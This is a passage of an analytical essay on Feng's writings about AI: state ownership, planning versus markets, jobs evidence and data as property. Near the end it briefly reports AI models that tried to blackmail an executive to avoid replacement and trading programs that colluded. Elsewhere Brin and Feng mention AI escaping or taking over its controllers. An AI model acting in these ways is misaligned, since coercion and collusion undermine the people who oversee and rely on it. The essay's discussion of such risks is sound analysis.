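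The fifth chapter is about how hard it is in China for the public to hold the executive to account, or for anyone to review whether a law is constitutional, and about the need for practical reforms. A likely forerunner is the interview Feng gave around 2015 about the constitutional oath, titled "Constitutional oath, people's supervision" (宪法宣誓,人民监督).

In the last chapter, Feng discusses AI and the future of justice. He asks what happens to ethics when human beings are no longer the most intelligent things around, and how people and machines should then deal with each other. He thinks that if machines can produce enough for everyone, AI could help bring about the communist ideals of liberation and shared abundance.

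So the themes of at least two of the six chapters, and probably three, go back to work Feng did before 2017. Whether he reprinted the old pieces or rewrote them, a reader who bought the book for its subtitle would have had to read a long way to reach the material on AI. Liu had complained about this kind of packaging, in which an author puts an "AI" label on writing about other subjects, though she did not name Feng.

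Feng had argued for years that exclusive rights over copyable things served private owners and were breaking down. For him, AI was a much bigger case of the same problem, because in the 2018 essay he expects the owners of AI to grow rich from intellectual property that controls the means of production. The older chapters explain why he went straight to ownership when many of his colleagues were asking whether a robot could be a legal person.

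They may also explain why Mishra found the book fragmented. A writer who puts together pieces on piracy, constitutional review and intelligent machines will struggle to give them one line of argument, and Feng's taste for allegory must have made this harder. Mishra otherwise admires the book, calling it "bold and thought-provoking". He praises Feng for linking historical criticism to present problems, and recommends the book to readers who like provocation more than to those who want a systematic account of AI.

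Mishra's sharpest complaint is about the politics. In his summary of Feng's position, AI does the work, the state owns and guides the AI, everybody shares the proceeds, and people are free to think and create. Mishra finds "a naive sanguinity" in this, which he considers odd in a writer so used to complicated ideas. To illustrate the position, he quotes a sentence about an "oligopoly of data billionaires". Readers could easily take it for a line from the book, but his footnote cites the reprinted essay. The charge of naivety does not depend on that sentence, because the book's last chapter, as Mishra describes it, also assumes that if machines can produce plenty, the state will share it out.

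## What did he say about AI, and does the argument hold?

The 2018 essay runs to well under a thousand words and has no figures or footnotes. Feng doesn't set out his argument step by step, but in order it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will leave most people without paid work.
2. If private companies own AI, a small group will collect the gains, as rent on the IP that controls production.
3. People can put up with an unequal market while industry gives most of them jobs. Once industry produces only joblessness, the state has to step in.
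4. Planned economies can now work, because big data and feedback loops can do what market prices used to do.
5. AI resembles nuclear and biochemical weapons, which only a strong and stable state can keep safe.

Feng concludes that the state should own the most advanced AI and share out what it produces, and that China can lead the way. He welcomes the end of wage labour, which he calls the dream of communism, and thinks losing one's job is a disaster only if somebody else owns the robot.

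The weapons comparison would support state ownership even if nobody lost a job, so a wrong forecast about employment would weaken the essay's case without defeating it.

### Will there be mass unemployment?

Feng calls mass unemployment inevitable but gives no date and no evidence. Replying to Feng in *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (Quillette, 2022), Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher, and Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, point out that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* has been running covers about robots causing mass unemployment since 1964. Decades of false alarms are a reason to doubt Feng's prediction. They are a weaker reason if the new machines can learn almost any kind of work, because people who lost jobs to earlier machines could usually move to work that those machines couldn't do.

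By 2026 there was some evidence of harm to young workers but little sign of mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Some may have found jobs in other occupations, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of them were out of work. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

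If Feng is right, a drop in hiring of beginners is roughly what we would expect to see first, but we would also expect it if companies were making a one-time adjustment and then resumed hiring as before. AI is still improving quickly, so a few years of data can't show that he is wrong about the long run, but "inevitable" was too strong a word in 2018 and still is.

### Who would collect the gains?

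Feng thought IP was collapsing, yet he expected it to make the owners of AI all-powerful. These views are consistent if a company keeps its AI on its own servers, where customers can use it but can't copy it. Feng doesn't make this argument in the essay, and many developers now let anyone download their models.

China's Marxist economists see this openness as a reason for hope, according to Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister (*China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, Pearls and Irritations, 2026). In their theory, only human labour creates economic value. If robots make nearly everything, and even the smallest manufacturer can get the software for very little, goods become so plentiful that their prices collapse and there is little left to collect rent on. These economists arrive at much the same communism as Feng, but through cheap AI that everyone can use. Feng's wording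 is compatible with this route, because he wants to bar private companies from holding "exclusive" technology, and a company that publishes its technology no longer holds it exclusively.

Even if the gains go mostly to a few owners, a government could tax those gains and leave the companies in private hands. Feng thinks taxation has already failed, and cites the profits that Google and Apple kept in offshore havens. He had a point, although the European Union's highest court ruled in 2024 that Apple owed Ireland about 13 billion euros in back taxes.

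Bennett and Welsh call Feng's choice between AI oligarchs and a one-party state a false dichotomy. They say that laissez-faire capitalism is extinct and that half of the British budget goes on health, education and welfare. But they also exaggerate what Feng wants. He calls only for the state to step in when it has no good alternative, not for a revolution of workers and peasants.

The American science-fiction writer David Brin (2018) is more sympathetic to Feng's diagnosis in *Central Control over AI... and everything else*. He agrees that automation will require a new social contract and that wealth is concentrating at the top. But he would give every citizen shares in the means of production, so that ownership spreads instead of passing from one small group to another.

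Feng's best answer to both proposals is that very rich owners can lobby against a tax and that Western law, in his view, protects private property above everything else. But owners strong enough to block a tax could surely also block the seizure of their companies, so the objection applies at least as strongly to his own plan.

### Can data replace prices?

The usual objection to planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 he argued that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know why it is scarce. Each does so in a way that only they know is practical. A planner would first have to collect all that scattered knowledge, much of which is never written down.

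Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote Feng's claim about market signals and reply that no AI could get the necessary information. People's wants keep changing, and even the value of water depends on what they would give up for it. A planning system would have to model every participant's thoughts in real time. It would also have to predict other AI systems, which would be predicting it in turn. In 2018, Xu similarly distinguished hard data, which people can measure and pass on, from soft data, which they can't. He thought big data would therefore always be incomplete, and that abolishing markets would destroy the incentive to innovate.

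Defenders of planning have a better reply than Feng gives in the essay. In a lecture the following year he mentioned a Soviet mathematician whose model of planning from the 1960s had won a Nobel prize. He must mean Leonid Kantorovich, who shared the economics prize in 1975, though Kantorovich published the basic method in 1939. In modern notation, the planner chooses the levels *x* of all productive activities so as to

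maximise *c·x*, subject to *Ax ≤ b* and *x ≥ 0*.

Here *c* is the value the planner puts on each activity's output, *A* is how much of each resource each activity uses up, and *b* is the available stock of resources. Solving the problem also shows how much total value would rise with one more unit of each resource. If tin is scarce, this number is high for tin. So a planner can calculate something very like prices without a market, and faster computers make this practical for many more goods.

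The difficulty is obtaining *A*, *b* and *c*. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed an answer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). People would earn credits for their work and spend them in shops. If a product sold out, the planners would raise its price and make more of it. If it piled up, they would lower its price and make less. The planners would learn what people want from their purchases, without modelling anyone's thoughts.

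I think this is a good answer to Robson and Tosi's demand for a model of every mind, because markets work without one too, and a planner only has to do as well as a market. Every trader also has to predict other predictors.

The reply works much less well for products that don't exist yet, because nobody has bought them, and for factory reports. Soviet managers often understated what their plants could produce to get easier targets, and a faster computer would have processed the same false numbers. The scheme also keeps shops and prices for consumers, so it isn't quite the alternative to market signals that Feng promised. He may not have wanted one, since elsewhere in the essay he writes of a "planned market economy".

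Bennett and Welsh add an argument from machine learning. A learning system has to balance exploitation, doing what has worked best so far, against exploration, trying something else in case it works better. They argue that many independent agents explore more than one central controller, and that a general intelligence, however good, will lose on particular tasks to something specialised for them. They also describe AI as a brittle mimic that breaks when anything unusual happens. That description is out of date, but the argument about exploration doesn't depend on it. A better reply is that a central government can also experiment. China has often tried out reforms in a few cities before extending them nationwide, though the government decides which experiments to stop.

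On balance, computers have made Feng's claim more plausible for goods whose production and demand are well known. He gives no reason to think they have solved the problems of invention or of people lying to the planner.

### The weapons comparison, and China

Feng says that individuals and private companies should not hold core AI platforms, just as they should not hold nuclear or biochemical weapons. The comparison has weaknesses. International treaties ban states from holding biological and chemical weapons too. In the United States, private companies own nuclear power stations under government licence, which suggests that a state can control a dangerous technology without owning it. Feng's case for nationalising AI also depends on AI being useful everywhere, whereas nuclear weapons have few uses.

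Still, his critics Bennett and Welsh concede more to Feng than they seem to notice. They prefer distributed control except where one person's failure could do as much harm as everyone's. Their example is a button that ends the world, which fewer people should be able to press. If advanced AI is that dangerous, their exception supports Feng, at least on keeping it in few hands. So they disagree with him largely about how bad the worst accident could be, and neither side says much about that.

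Brin asks what happens when the AI becomes smarter than the officials in charge of it. A hierarchy that nobody may question would then be very easy for the AI to take over. Feng's essay never considers that AI might escape its owners. It discusses only "social well-being and security", though Brin presents it as if it had already dealt with this kind of danger. State ownership also does little about the global "battle between robots" that Feng fears, because if every government owned its country's AI, the battle would be between governments.

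Feng offers one piece of evidence for China's advantage, that Alibaba and Tencent, unlike Western companies, "are monitored by the state" and don't consider themselves above social control. Later events supported his point about control. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. But a state that can control a company may still not share the proceeds with the public. Feng's contrast over offshore havens is also weak, because the listed parent companies of both Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands.

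When the essay came out, Boing Boing objected that Feng assumed China would stop being corrupt and controlled by its own oligarchs once there was plenty for everyone. Varoufakis, who is far more sympathetic to the Marxists, ends with the same doubt, asking whether a parasitic elite will use the robots to enrich itself.

Brin makes a more fundamental objection. He says planners keep running into a "wall", as when Soviet methods that had built dams and steelworks in the 1930s failed once people wanted decent refrigerators. Japan's planners later hit a wall too, and he expects the same in China, because small ruling groups suppress criticism, which he considers the only cure for error. Bennett and Welsh likewise predict that fear of speaking freely will make the economy stagnate in the long run. The automated supply chains that Varoufakis describes in 2026 don't look much like stagnation, but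 neither prediction included a date.

### The Shanghai lecture

Feng's latest known statement on AI is a lecture, "Who Is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" (谁害怕人工智能), which he gave in Shanghai on 20 April 2019. The newspaper *Wenhui* printed an account of it a week later, with his answers to audience questions. He may have spoken on the subject since, but no statement from 2022 or later has been found, so his opinion of today's chatbots is unknown.

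Feng began with unemployment and intelligent weapons, which he said were already in heavy use in Libya's civil war. Most of the lecture was about phones. The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi* (隐私), combines "hidden" and "private", and he argued that people are losing what is private because they can no longer hide it. He said that phone owners hand over personal information continuously from the day they buy the phone.

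He saw this as the reverse of the IP business, because an internet platform gives its service away or sells it cheaply and takes data in return. Lawmakers had not decided who owns the data. If users owned their data, he said, Facebook could not operate, because it would need contracts with hundreds of millions of people. But he thought data were already property in practice, because people trade them countless times a day and anything people can trade has the status of property.

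The reasoning is a bit hasty. People also trade their labour, and an hour of a hairdresser's work is not property that the customer can resell. Facebook does have contracts with all its users, and Feng himself explains how it gets them.

It gets them by what he calls hard rules (硬规则). His first example is the iron railing down the middle of many Chinese roads. A traffic law has to be publicised, and drivers may still ignore it, but a railing keeps cars on their own side without any need for persuasion. Phone terms work similarly, since the user can press "agree" or "cancel" but in practice has to agree to use the phone. The terms were set without consulting users or a vote in any legislature. Feng feared that law as a whole was moving this way, with companies writing more and more of the rules and choosing the profitable ones.

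This part of what Feng has said about AI has lasted best, because it doesn't depend on a forecast about jobs or communism, and anyone who has tried to refuse an app's terms can check it. But he treats the phone's rules as the same kind of constraint as a railing, which a driver can't argue with. A court can strike out an unfair term in a standard contract, so the phone's rules are hard only as long as judges and regulators leave them alone.

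He also worried that machines would shape people's taste. He compared phone interfaces to McDonald's food, which he described as a laboratory product adjusted until children everywhere liked it. He said the designers want users to be unable to get away. He applied this to Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot that wrote poems. Other people asked whether it could equal the Tang poet Du Fu, but Feng thought its makers wanted a market, and he asked what would happen to readers. If machines learned to produce verse that children liked from the start, he expected only a few academics would still read Du Fu. His idea of matching products to human genes is speculation, but his worry doesn't depend on it, because people can acquire a taste for whatever they grow up with.

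His remarks in Shanghai are very different in mood from the essay, which ends with the slogan "Robots of the world, unite!" He compared people to frogs in slowly heating water and said the ultimate challenge was to decide whether they need the machines at all. He expected machines to become conscious one day and go their own way, beyond human control, perhaps keeping people as pets. When someone asked what areas AI could not enter, he named religion and the need for a companion, but said people would have to keep the machines out because they might well be capable of entering.

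Self-interest links this fear to his politics. Feng told a student that machines learn values from the people who train them, and that the first principle of capitalist society is self-interest. A machine that learned this would pursue its own advantage, like the "rational" person in an economics textbook, and that would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. Some evidence now supports the general worry. Robson and Tosi mention trading programs that colluded in simulated stock markets, and AI models that tried to blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. But they take this as a reason not to let AI plan an economy, and it is hard to see why state ownership would remove the danger, since states also have interests, as the weapons Feng had just described to his audience suggest.

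### More government, or less?

Midway through the lecture, Feng complained that smart devices would draw governments much further into business than in the industrial age, which he said was bad for a healthy socialist market economy. In the ideal market economy, he said, the government only does part of the regulating, handles some registration and keeps order. By the end he was offering a choice between corporate monopoly based on IP and the nationalisation of data, with the government deeply involved in writing the rules. He said the second could lead to communism, because planning had been unsuitable only when technology was poor.

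The two passages are consistent if the first describes what is good for a market economy and the second what should replace it. Government involvement would then be a sign of trouble under the present system and a normal part of the next. He probably meant this, and it fits the essay, where he expects growing regulation to lead towards planning. But this reading doesn't account for the transition, when the state is already heavily involved in business and abundance has not yet arrived.

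It also leaves his complaint about hard rules unanswered. He objected that companies impose rules on people who had no say in them, but the government put up the railing. He spoke approvingly of Chinese cities with a camera every fifty metres, credited the cameras with a large fall in violent crime, and conceded only that they might be unsettling for privacy. If the state owned the data as well as the cameras, citizens would have no more chance to press "cancel" than before, and they could not switch to another provider.

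Feng had long complained about how hard it is to hold the executive to account in China, but he did not raise this problem in Shanghai. China has since taken neither of the two directions he described. In December 2022, the Party and government issued guidelines that set aside the question of who owns data and instead divide the rights to hold, process and sell it, so that companies can trade data under state supervision.
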